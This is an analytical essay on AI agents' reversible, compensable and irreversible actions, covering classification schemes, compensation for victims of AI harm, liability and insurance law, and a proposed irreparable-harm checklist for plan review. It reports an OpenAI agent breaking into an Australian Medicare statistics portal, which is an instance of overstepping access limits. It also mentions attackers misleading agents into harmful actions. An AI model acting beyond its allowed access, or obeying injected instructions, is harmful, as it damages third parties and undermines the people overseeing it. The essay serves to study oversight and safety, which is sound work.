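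Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, consider what happens when a user changes her mind while an agent is working. They define a compensable action as one that has no exact inverse, but that a further action can offset well enough to leave the world "acceptable under the new specification", meaning the user's revised instructions. Their examples are sending a correction after an email and canceling a ticket for a fee. They prove that if an agent has already taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new instructions, no planning can avoid the burden of offsetting it. This follows almost immediately from their definitions, but it is useful in practice because it implies that only better tools, such as a booking service with free cancellation, can reduce that burden.

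The user's instructions therefore determine whether the compensation is good enough. Suppose a manager has an agent email the staff that a cashier was dismissed for theft, and then realizes she named the wrong man. She tells the agent to send a correction, and it does. By this definition, the agent has compensated for the first email. Some colleagues may still no longer trust the cashier, but the definition doesn't include his opinion of whether the correction was enough.

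Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, give compensation a score. Before an agent uses a tool, their software searches a hand-written list for an action that would offset the effect. The score for a compensating action is

w × (1 − loss)

Here w is the list writer's confidence in the entry, and the loss, which is at least 0 and less than 1, measures what remains after the compensation, such as a cancellation fee. With full confidence and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.9, which is above the threshold of 0.8, so the agent may proceed. A loss of 0.3 gives a score of 0.7, so the software blocks the action. If a plan to undo something has several steps, the software uses the lowest score among them.

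The list writer sets one figure for each type of loss, so a cancellation fee counts the same for someone with savings as for someone who needs the money for rent. In simulated customer service, the check raised the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and industry, and it often lowered the scores of stronger models. Kang and colleagues caution that these scores don't measure how much harm the check prevented.

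### The five Reversibility Classes

The most detailed scheme comes from *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026), which sorts an agent's actions into five classes and rates 536 tools that agents can use. In the table, the principal is the party whose authority the agent relies on, usually the person or company it acts for.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
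| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the principal can put it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
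| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act without explicit permission | 115 |

An action with several effects is classed by its most severe effect, and an unknown tool counts as R4. Deliberately sending information to outsiders also counts as R4, even if the agent can delete the message afterwards. Here Waghmare and Sufi are closer to the courts, which treat the disclosure of a secret as irreparable, than to Zhai and colleagues, who accept a correction as compensation for an email.

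Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are in R4 and only 9% are in R2. If these ratings are right, compensation is an option for very few of these tools. But the ratings are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI help, and the percentages reflect the number of tools, not how often agents use them.

Most of these tools already carry labels, but the labels are not enough to tell which tools belong in R2. The tools follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to software, which lets developers mark a tool as read-only, as destructive, or as reaching outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes. A read-only tool becomes R0. Any other tool that reaches outside systems becomes R4. The remaining tools become R3 if destructive and R1 if not.

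No combination of labels produces R2, because none of them describes a compensating action, what it costs or how long it stays available. A hotel booking tool with free cancellation until Friday could have the same labels as one that never gives refunds. Waghmare and Sufi could check the labels of 13 of their R2 tools, and the translation put 11 in R4 and two in R1. A check that relied on the labels would be too strict with the 11 and skip the approval that the other two need.

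### Who has to accept the leftover harm?

Compensation in R2 doesn't have to be complete. Waghmare and Sufi allow "a bounded difference accepted by the principal". In their example, an agent creates a table in a database and then deletes it, which leaves behind an empty internal table. The database's owner is the only person affected and can reasonably accept this difference.

This rule is harder to justify when the leftover harm falls on someone else. Suppose a dental clinic's agent cancels the wrong patient's appointment and then rebooks him for 11 days later. The clinic, which is the principal, may be satisfied because it has as many appointments as before, but the patient has 11 more days of toothache. The definition of R2 does not require anyone to ask him whether the new appointment makes up for that. A judge considering an injunction would ask whether money could repair the patient's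 loss, and the clinic's satisfaction would not answer that question.

Waghmare and Sufi write that a compensable action can seriously hurt people before the compensation arrives, and that developers should assess severity separately. They also warn that a refund button does not prove that the consequences are limited. These cautions are sensible, but developers must still rely on the separate assessment to identify the harm to the patient. The name "compensable" also encourages developers to assume, mistakenly, that the people affected will be fine.

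### How reliable are the ratings?

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, including every tool in R1 and R2, and settled on ratings for 148. Of these, 75 (51%) matched the original rating, 67 were more severe and six were less severe. An AI system had proposed 139 of the new ratings, which Sufi approved in batches, so the review can't show which set of ratings is more accurate. The 51% match rate also doesn't apply to all 536 tools, because the sample included far more R1 and R2 tools than a random one would.

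The changes in ratings suggest that the boundaries of the compensable class are unclear. Of the 18 tools first rated R2, five stayed there and 11 moved to more severe classes. Sufi left the other two unrated because he had too little evidence about how they worked. Both handle payments; one sets up a recipient on the payment service Stripe, and the other converts currency. Another 15 tools moved from R1 to R2, which ended up with 26 tools, including the five that had stayed.

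Many of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to count possible failures. These depend on where and how someone uses the tool, so even a more careful reviewer could not settle them from the tool's description alone.

### What happened when researchers tried to undo things

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether some of the recovery methods work. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file, and then a second writer changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original file in all four versions of the test, but it also erased the second writer's work. Another method compared versions of the file and removed only the agent's edit, which preserved the second writer's work. When the agent and the second writer had changed the same line, this method left the file unchanged so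 that a person could decide.

The same thing happened with a database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table destroyed the new row. The database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so anyone who compared only the two states would have called the recovery perfect. In both cases the remedy harmed a bystander, much as an injunction can harm people outside the lawsuit.

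Other results depended on details that are not apparent from the tool's name. Git, a program that tracks changes to code, has a standard command for undoing a saved change. It usually worked, but if a merge of two versions was in progress, it lost the record of that merge. When the researchers closed a browser tab that held unsaved text and then reopened it, Chromium and Firefox recovered text from a plain box, while Safari did not. All three lost text from a more elaborate editor.

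These tests are small. Waghmare and Sufi used invented files and databases and chose cases to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in practice. No two people edited anything at once, and no outsider saw the changes. The main recovery tests also provide very little evidence about compensation. The only R2 tool in the Git and database tests creates a table, and nobody in any of the experiments paid a fee, received a refund or suffered a real loss.

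The researchers also applied their check to recordings of 2,158 earlier agent runs. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, nine times more than a simple rule of requiring approval before every change. In 29 other runs, an attacker had misled the agent and the researchers could identify the harmful action. The check would have held all 29 actions for approval, and the simple rule would have held 18. The whole improvement came from treating web visits as a possible way to leak data, so it isn't evidence that distinguishing compensable actions makes agents safer. The recordings also can't show whether a person would have refused the harmful requests.

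### Payments and messages

Several of these schemes treat a completed payment as irreversible, although courts usually find lost money the easiest harm to repair. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that work through ordinary screens and buttons, lists financial settlements as irreversible but a mistaken notification as compensable, because the agent can send a cancellation message. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which grades 12 types of action, also rates moving funds as irreversible, but it rates a trade that the agent can still cancel as partially reversible.

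Suppose an agent sends $2,000 to the wrong supplier and has no tool for pulling the money back. The agent's designer would consider the payment final, but a judge would consider the loss compensable if the supplier can repay it. If the agent instead sends out a false notification about a customer's debts, the designer may consider the action reversible because the agent can easily send a cancellation. A judge may consider the harm irreparable because the customer may have lost the trust of people she can't identify.

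Both ways of classifying make sense for their own purpose, but it would be a mistake to assume that an action classified as compensable under either scheme can cause only compensable harm. The screen design in *Task-State Governance* marks the effects that its undo button cannot reverse, which reduces the related risk that users will assume it reverses everything.

### Grading harm by what victims can recover

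An older proposal focuses on the people affected. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) sets out an impact assessment designed for the Council of Europe, an organization of European states that promotes human rights. The assessment grades each possible harm by its remediability, a term from United Nations guidance for businesses that means the ability to restore people to a situation at least as good as, or equivalent to, the one they were in before.

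| Remediability | How far people can recover | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Perhaps not at all | Death, long-term illness |
| Low | With serious difficulty and lasting effects | Economic loss, property damage |
| Medium | With some difficulty | Extra costs, stress |
| High | Without any problem | Time spent correcting information |

Economic loss gets a low grade because Leslie and colleagues ask how hard it would be for someone to recover. That is closer to Justice Marshall's concern about dismissed employees who can't pay the rent than to the usual expectation of judges in the wage cases that back pay will repair the harm. The examples are crude, since losing $20 is easier to get over than many kinds of stress, but they are only a starting point. The assessors must also ask whether some groups would find it harder to recover than others, and the people who might be harmed, or their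 representatives, help answer.

The framework also ranks responses to harm: avoid it, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position and, if none of these is possible or effective, compensate them. A developer can't substitute a planned payment for the first three, which is close to the philosophical objection that compensation should not justify a harm in advance. The assessment covers an AI system as a whole, during its design and at later reviews. It could help a developer decide which kinds of action need approval, but it is far too slow to repeat before every email an agent sends.

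In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) apply some of the same concern to individual types of action. They want developers to decide before release whether the effects of each type are reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible. "Pausable" overlaps with the others, because a bank transfer scheduled for tomorrow is pausable today and may be irreversible once it goes through. The label is still useful because a pause, like a preliminary injunction, gives people time to find a mistake.

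They also insist that developers judge an undo by its consequences. Restoring a file on one computer, for instance, doesn't withdraw a version the public has already downloaded. They want more evidence and a more independent review before an agent takes a type of action that is hard to repair. When an agent cancels a nonrefundable ticket, they note, the remedy may have to be compensation, and the passenger who needs it may not be the person who instructed the agent. They therefore want the passenger to have a reference number for the action, the name of whoever is responsible for reviewing it, and a way to challenge it.

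Such arrangements rarely appear in public documents about agents. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical guides and similar sources, and found that 40 clearly explained how agents use tools. Only two clearly explained how to recover from a wrong action, and only one explained how an affected person could challenge it. These low numbers are more striking because the documents were chosen for their technical detail. But a company may well have a complaints office or a refund policy that it doesn't mention in its technical documents.

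## Are people harmed by AI systems compensated in practice?

An agent's designer may classify an action as compensable because a refund or payment could make up for the harm, but that does not help the person harmed unless somebody pays. Records of past AI incidents suggest that payment is uncommon, although these records come mostly from news reports and omit some of what happens in private.

### What happens after an AI system does harm

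In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) recorded how people, companies and governments responded to 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public, volunteer-run collection of AI controversies. They counted a response as compensation only if the people harmed received money or some other material remedy.

| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
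| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11% |
| Fine, criminal charge, dismissal or other penalty | 114 | 11% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |

About 15% of incidents led to any remedy, but that figure includes penalties as well as compensation. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and such fines go to the government.

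The payments varied a lot. A background-check company and its subsidiary provided $10.5 million to people affected by inaccurate reports, while a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 for reputational damage caused by its autocomplete suggestions. These sums don't show whether the money covered the losses.

Xiao and colleagues developed their categories by reading 200 of the incidents, then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to apply them across the collection. The model read each incident's summary and the linked articles, listed who had done what, and marked each kind of response as present or absent. The researchers required it to cite evidence from the text for each label.

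The researchers compared the model's answers with human coders' answers on 200 incidents, 20 for each of ten kinds of response. The model was right 87% of the time overall, but on only 16 of the 20 incidents that tested compensation. Half of those 20 were positive examples, but compensation is rare in the full collection, so we can't infer from the 80% score how many of the 65 are correct. The true number could be higher or lower.

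The study's reliance on news reports is probably a bigger problem. A company that pays an injured customer privately may require her to keep quiet, so journalists don't hear about the payment and compensation looks rarer than it is. News reports also miss harms that nobody noticed and therefore nobody paid for, which makes compensation look more common than it is. Some of the lawsuits were still unresolved when the study stopped collecting incidents in December 2024.

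Many of the incidents would not have led to a payment anyway. For example, users criticized one photo filter for promoting European standards of beauty, and few courts would award damages for that. The 6% figure shows that compensation is not the usual response when an AI incident makes the news, but it does not measure how often people with good claims get paid.

### How often does anyone stop the harm?

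Being able to stop a harm matters more if its victims are unlikely to be compensated. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor, examined a different collection, the AI Incident Database, and kept 1,213 incidents in which an AI system was central to the harm. In 972 of them, about 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the harm.

Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into and bruised a small child, then resumed its patrol. The case counted as no stop even though the mall took its robots out of service within days. The collection also exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a failure that someone quietly catches in time is less likely to be reported.

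For each of the 972 incidents, Perez also asked whether a stop had been possible.

| What prevented a stop | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone could have stopped the system but did not | 340 |
| The technology existed, but nobody had the legal authority to require its use | 506 |
| Nobody had built the necessary technology | 126 |

This suggests that the law is a bigger obstacle than engineering, but the result depends on some debatable choices. Two language models from rival companies coded the incidents separately, and their answers on whether a stop was feasible matched only about 60% of the time before Perez resolved the differences. Perez also treated deepfakes and other AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, even though platforms can't reliably screen out such content in advance. The pattern was reversed for agents, where the missing part was technical in 30 of the 35 incidents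 in which a stop was possible but missing.

Courts ordered only 41 of the 241 stops, and just 13 of those rested on private claims such as breach of contract. Perez argues that courts are generally too slow to deal with small harms spread over many victims, and depend too much on a claimant coming forward. The claimant has to recognize the injury and be able to afford a lawsuit. Copies of a private photograph may spread faster than a judge can act, and courts are even less able to deal with a catastrophe that unfolds in hours.

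The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US law in 2025, removed some of this delay for one kind of harm. A person can ask a platform to remove intimate images published without her consent, and the platform has 48 hours to comply. She doesn't need a court order, but she still has to find out that the images are there.

### Why victims go unpaid

People can't claim compensation for a harm they don't know about. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agency did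 not notice the message until the following afternoon.

The agency therefore could not make a claim for nearly twelve weeks, and OpenAI knew about the breach at least four weeks before the agency did. There may have been little to claim for, since OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. But if the agent had copied those records, the patients could not have sought compensation or watched for fraud during that time.

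Victims who know they were harmed may have lost too little to sue. If a pricing agent overcharges 200,000 shoppers by $3 each, the shoppers lose $600,000 in total, but none of them will hire a lawyer over $3. A class action can combine their claims, as when the delivery company DoorDash paid $2.5 million to settle a suit over misleading tipping practices. But many American consumer contracts rule out class actions and require each customer to go to arbitration alone.

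Combining claims works better when each claim is worth more. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. That case concerned how the company obtained the books, not anything its model did.

It can also be hard to prove that the AI system caused the loss. Suppose an employer's screening software cuts an older applicant's chance of being hired from 2% to 1%. If she is rejected, she can't show that she would probably have got the job without the software, because her chance would still have been only 2%. She may still have a claim for discrimination, but a court would struggle to say how much money she lost. If the system is an AI agent, the person harmed may also have to work out whether the fault lay with the company that trained the model, the one that gave it tools or the one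 that deployed it. Those companies have most of the records that person would need.

Finally, the wrongdoer may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, like the roofer with $5,000 in the bank. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company that can't lose more than it owns also has less reason to prevent accidents or buy insurance.

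Suppose a company with $50,000 in assets runs an agent that controls the heating in apartment buildings. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent will turn off the heat during a freeze and burst the pipes, causing $1 million of damage. A $3,000 sensor would halve that risk for a year. The sensor is worth buying, because it would prevent $5,000 of damage on average. But the company can lose at most $50,000, so the sensor would save it only $250 on average, and it has no financial reason to buy it.

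The company also has little reason to insure itself. A policy covering the full $1 million would cost at least $10,000 a year, but going without one costs the company only $500 a year on average. The building's owners and tenants bear the rest of the risk.

OpenAI could have paid for any modest loss from the Medicare breach, so being judgment-proof was not the problem there. It is more likely to be a problem with small businesses that use agents, or with a disaster too large for even a leading AI company to pay for.

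### What new liability rules would change

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by AI systems prove their claims. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. It would also have let them order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it did not expect governments and the European Parliament to agree on it.

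The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Victims have to show that a product was defective, but not that the maker was careless. If the technical evidence would be excessively hard for them to obtain or understand, a court can presume the defect or its link to the damage.

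The directive covers death, injury, damage to personal property and the loss of personal data. If the heating agent was defective, a tenant could recover the cost of a ruined sofa. But it doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it would not help the job applicant. It also compensates only individuals, so a company that owned the building would need some other claim.

In the United States, people harmed by AI systems mostly rely on state laws about negligence and defective products, and lawyers dispute whether software counts as a product. A Senate bill from September 2025, the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue the developers under federal law. This would give victims a clearer claim, but they would still have to collect any money a court awarded them.

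Australia's plans focus more on penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator could penalize AI companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. An official review also suggested making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model. Penalties don't compensate victims, but faster notification would remove one obstacle to a claim. The rule as announced covers notice to the government, so private victims would benefit only if someone then told them.

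### Insurers are excluding AI

An insurer can pay for harm when the business that caused it can't. A standard general liability policy covers a business's liability for injuries, property damage and some other wrongs, such as defamation. It would normally cover damage like that from the burst pipes.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for harm arising from generative AI. The law firm Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* quotes the exclusion's definition, which covers any system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". That probably includes the language model inside most agents. If the heating company's policy contained this exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay, and the building's owners could recover at most the company's $50,000.

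A lawyer interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) said that by July insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use this exclusion and two related ones. It is still unclear how many policies contain them, but Insurance News expected this year's renewals to give the first real indication.

Other policies may still cover some losses. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, suggests that cyber insurance might cover some privacy claims, and that cyber or property insurance might pay when an AI failure interrupts a company's business. But business interruption cover pays the insured company for its own losses and does not compensate the people its system harmed.

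Many insurance policies do not mention AI. A think tank has warned that this silence could lead to disputed claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). A broad exclusion would not necessarily be clearer. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said it could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). If a company has no money to compensate a victim without an insurance payout, the victim has to wait while the company and its insurer argue over the wording.

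A few firms sell insurance for AI systems. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. If the insurer expected an AI agent to get 5% of orders wrong, the policy might not pay for a costly mistake unless the error rate rose above 5%. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for agents with an audit against a safety standard.

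Few businesses seem to have this kind of cover. In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally said that most companies had not bought AI-specific policies. Her company supplies insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but Shavell's argument also implies that small companies would be reluctant to buy cover.

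Governments could make insurance compulsory, as most do for drivers. If the heating company had to buy full cover, and the insurer charged $10,000 without the sensor and $5,000 with it, the company would save $2,000 overall by buying the $3,000 sensor. This works only if the insurer can check that the sensor is installed and knows roughly how much it reduces the risk. Insurers have decades of data on car accidents but very little on harm caused by AI agents.

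Compulsory insurance is also limited, because no insurer would promise to cover a disaster that could bankrupt the insurer too. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil suggests making developers pay for such risks earlier. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. This would give the developer a reason to be careful while it could still pay. But the extra money would go to the victims of the small accident, and if the catastrophe happened later, most of its victims would still not be compensated.

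### Setting money aside in advance

The law could also require a company to provide money for compensation before its AI agent starts work. US coal mining companies already have to post a bond so that regulators can restore the land if the company goes bankrupt. A similar rule for agents would work much like the bonds that courts require before granting an injunction.

If the heating company had to deposit $200,000, the building's owners and tenants could collect that much even if the company failed, but they would still be short most of the $1 million. The deposit also might not make the company buy the sensor, which pays for itself only if the company has more than $600,000 of its own money at stake. A deposit of more than $600,000 would protect people better, but it would keep most small companies out of the business, including careful ones.

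Escrow is cheaper but covers less. A neutral party holds the customer's payment and releases it only when the agent has done the job properly. If a landlord's $2,000 monthly fee is in escrow when the pipes burst, he can get the $2,000 back. His tenants get nothing, because they were not part of the arrangement. Escrow therefore suits disputes over whether an agent did what its customer paid for, such as booking the right hotel, but does little for bystanders.

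Both arrangements also need someone to decide when to release the money. An automatic rule can pay out quickly when the failure is easy to verify, such as a missed delivery. Such a rule is harder to write for a false rumor or a biased hiring decision, where people may disagree about whether the agent caused any harm. A deposit also pays only people who know they have a claim. If OpenAI had set money aside for the owners of the websites its agents visited, Services Australia would have had no reason to ask for any of it before September.

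## Would a compensation test work for approving AI plans?

Money set aside for compensation does little good if nobody has thought about who might need it. The best time to do that is before the agent acts, when someone can still refuse its plan. Judges face a similar choice before trial, when they ask whether a harm would be irreparable. The same question could help a person who has to approve a plan, but it would need some changes because a plan reviewer has different information from a judge and makes far more decisions.

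### How plan review works

In plan review, one component proposes a plan and another forecasts what would happen if an agent carried it out. A person or a separate system then approves the plan, refuses it, or sends it back for changes. No agent can access the email account, the database or the bank until the plan is approved.

Eric Drexler, writing at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, calls a similar arrangement an open agency. Some models would produce competing plans, independent critics would compare them, and other agents would carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and deadlines. *Roadmap for a Collaborative Prototype of an Open Agency* summarizes a related design that also separates modeling the world, planning and acting. *Faramesh* (2026) describes software that controls agents. An agent can revise a proposal freely, but the software treats any action already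 carried out as irreversible.

The nearest thing to a compensation test is a system called Recourse, described by Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*. It would let an agent take a risky action only if its operator had already set terms, including what the action can affect, how to repair a failure, what evidence would prove the remaining loss, how much the operator would pay, and a bond to cover the payment. For example, an agent could change a database if the operator had a recent backup, promised to pay up to $1,000 for lost rows and downtime, and posted a $10,000 bond.

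In one simulation, Recourse left 2,470 units of uncompensated harm, compared with 5,000 for a system that only repaired what it could. Slightly more than half of that improvement came from refusing some actions, and the rest from payments. Data leaks, irreversible transfers and physical effects need separate approval, whatever the operator offers to pay.

Bindschaedler and colleagues drew on payment and arbitration systems, not on injunction law. It appears that no published scheme has a reviewer apply the courts' idea of irreparable harm to an AI system's plan. The test below is therefore new, and it is untested. It turns the conditions behind the decided cases into a checklist.

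### Six questions about each harm

For each harm in the forecast, the reviewer asks:

1. Who would bear it?
2. Could someone measure it in money?
3. Would money replace what the victim lost?
4. Who would pay, and from what funds?
5. Would the payment come in time?
6. Could the victim find out about the harm and claim the money?

If the reviewer can't identify the victims or name a payer with enough money, that counts as a "no", as does an answer of "nobody knows". The reviewer treats the harm as irreparable if there is even one "no".

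The questions about measurement, replacement, funds and timing come from the four conditions that explain most of the decided cases. The tariff refunds show why the reviewer should also ask whether victims could claim compensation.

*Right-to-Act* (2026), a protocol for checking AI decisions before execution, has the same all-or-nothing form as the compensation test. One failed condition blocks the action, and high scores elsewhere cannot offset it. Ruling out offsets makes sense for the compensation test too, since a payer's wealth does not help someone whose secret has been revealed. But a "no" in the compensation test should send that step to someone who can weigh the harm, rather than block the plan automatically, because a $10 loss that nobody will ever repay gets the same label as a death.

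Losses that only the business would bear need separate treatment from losses that would fall on others. A business can decide for itself what it is willing to lose, so its own losses don't need an outside payer, and an ordinary spending limit can control them.

The test would also count some losses as irreparable even though nobody has a right to avoid them. If a shop lawfully cuts its prices and a rival loses customers, the rival has no claim to compensation, so the test would treat ordinary competition as irreparable harm. Judges avoid this problem by counting only the harm that a mistaken ruling would cause. Similarly, the reviewer should apply the questions only to losses that would wrong someone. Identifying those losses takes some legal judgment, so a reviewer using the checklist still has to consider the merits.

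### A shop's plan

Suppose an online shop sells household and health goods and has $100,000 in the bank. Its agent proposes to do five things tonight: reprice 2,000 items, issue $40,000 in refunds, cancel a supplier's contract, send 50,000 customers' purchase records to an outside marketing firm, and delete old orders. A reviewer could ask whether the shop can restore its systems afterwards, or could ask the six questions, and the two approaches often give different answers.

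The shop keeps a copy of its old prices and can restore them in a minute. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a model for designing company software, requires every act an agent carries out on its own to be reversible in less than five minutes, and the shop would meet even that rule. But restoring the old prices doesn't repay customers who were overcharged. If the agent confuses two price lists and 1,500 customers each pay $4 too much, they lose $6,000 in total. The loss is easy to measure, the shop can repay it, and waiting a week to get $4 back hardly matters.

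Customers might not claim compensation, since most would not notice the harm. If the plan includes automatic refunds to their cards, the harm is compensable. Otherwise, the reviewer should mark it irreparable and ask the agent to add automatic refunds.

The refunds are nearly the opposite case. The agent can't pull back a payment it has sent, so a check based on whether the system's state can be restored would hold this step. If the agent pays the wrong people, the shop may lose $40,000, but that is the shop's own risk. The customers owed refunds would lose only money, which the shop could send them the next day if it can afford to pay twice.

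The supplier makes wooden spoons and sells most of them to the shop. The agent believes the contract lets the shop cancel without notice. If the agent is wrong, cancellation will cost her $18,000 in profit. The shop can easily restore the contract in its own records and apologize, but by then she may have given up her workshop. The $18,000 is measurable and the shop could pay it, but if she has to sue, the money will probably come after she has closed. The timing makes the harm irreparable unless the plan gives her enough notice or pays her on the day of the cancellation.

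Sending out the purchase records doesn't change the shop's database, so a check that only compared the database before and after would find nothing to restore. If a customer's purchases show that she is pregnant, the harm to her can fail nearly every question in the test. Nobody can say what her privacy was worth, money can't make other people forget, and she may never learn how they found out. Paying each customer even $100 would take $5 million, which the shop doesn't have. Waghmare and Sufi are just as strict about deliberate disclosure.

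The shop can restore the old orders only if it has a backup. Without one, deletion is irreversible even if nobody will ever want the records. The result of the compensation test depends on who would miss them. Suppose 600 customers have blenders under warranty and rely on the shop's records as proof of purchase. A customer who has lost her receipt could no longer prove her claim, so the harm to her is irreparable. If the orders are fifteen years old, deleting them may do no harm. Keeping them is also risky, because a thief could steal them, which would be another irreparable disclosure.

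| Step | Can the shop restore its systems? | Is there irreparable harm to others? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprice 2,000 items | Yes | No, if refunds are automatic | Customers may not notice a $4 error |
| Issue $40,000 in refunds | No | No, if the shop can pay twice | Customers have lost only money |
| Cancel the supplier's contract | Yes | Yes | She may close before the money comes |
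| Send out 50,000 purchase records | Yes, since nothing in them changes | Yes | Money can't make a disclosure private again |
| Delete old orders | Only with a backup | Yes, if there is no backup and someone needs them | Customers may lose the proof they need to claim |

The reviewer also has to look at the plan as a whole. Suppose the agent fixes the supplier problem by promising to pay the spoon maker $18,000 immediately. In the worst case, the shop would then spend $40,000 on mistaken refunds, $40,000 on correct ones, $6,000 on overcharged customers and $18,000 on the payment to the spoon maker. The total is $104,000, but the shop has only $100,000, so it could pay for each mistake alone but not for all of them. Recourse deals with this by requiring the bond to cover every open claim plus the largest possible new one.

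The sequence of the steps matters too. If the agent deletes the old orders before anyone has checked the refunds, the shop may not be able to tell who should have received a refund.

### What the questions add

The test requires the reviewer to count losses to outsiders, which a reversibility check can miss if it covers only what the agent's owner will accept. The spoon maker and the customers did not instruct the agent or agree to any loss.

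The reviewer also has to name a payer, which can expose a false assumption by the shop's owner, such as that the AI company would pay for its model's mistakes. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap their liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If the shop pays $200 a month, the cap is $2,400, which wouldn't even compensate the overcharged customers.

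The parties to an agreement can settle the question in advance. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) suggests that before signing, they record each remaining assumption, who accepts responsibility if it fails, and what they will do then. Hua and colleagues go further and have the company that provides the agent deposit money to back specific promises, for example that the agent will email only people on an approved list. If records show that the agent broke a promise, a fixed sum goes to the user who reported it. The provider has three days to produce the records, and if it doesn't, the user wins.

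This makes claiming much easier, but the reviewer still could not reliably answer "yes". In tests, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, or 79.8% when the agents kept better records. The system pays a set amount, whatever the victim actually lost. If the reserve runs low, claims are queued, and a dishonest provider could empty the reserve by triggering violations itself. Only someone registered for that session with the agent can claim, so the spoon maker would get nothing.

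The test also draws on a large number of decided cases. A reviewer who isn't sure whether a late payment is good enough can compare the case of the retired pilots with that of the children from the Saigon plane crash. Judges have disagreed about many of these cases, but they published their reasons. A score such as the 0.8 threshold in one of the agent checks has no comparable history.

### When the reviewer hears only the planner

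A judge considering an injunction hears from the person who expects to be harmed. Judges sometimes issue a temporary restraining order after hearing only one side, but that side is normally the one in danger. Someone reviewing the shop's plan may hear only from the agent that wants to carry it out, and not from anyone the plan could harm.

A separate forecaster is supposed to make up for this by predicting harms the planner left out. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In one setup, the agent could act only after a model predicted the consequences and a gate let the action through. In simulated digital work, this raised the safety scores of all four models tested, in one case from 77 to 85 out of 100. In simulated household work, the share of tasks finished safely rose from 20% to 33% for one model but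 fell from 28% to 21% for another.

The forecasts were often unreliable. Most actions are harmless, so a model could be right most of the time and still miss many of the dangerous ones. Several models did much worse when they had to predict more than one action ahead. That is a serious problem for a compensation test, because the spoon maker closes her workshop months after the agent sends its email. Forecasts can also give false comfort, as in one run where an agent went ahead without further checks because the predicted risk was zero.

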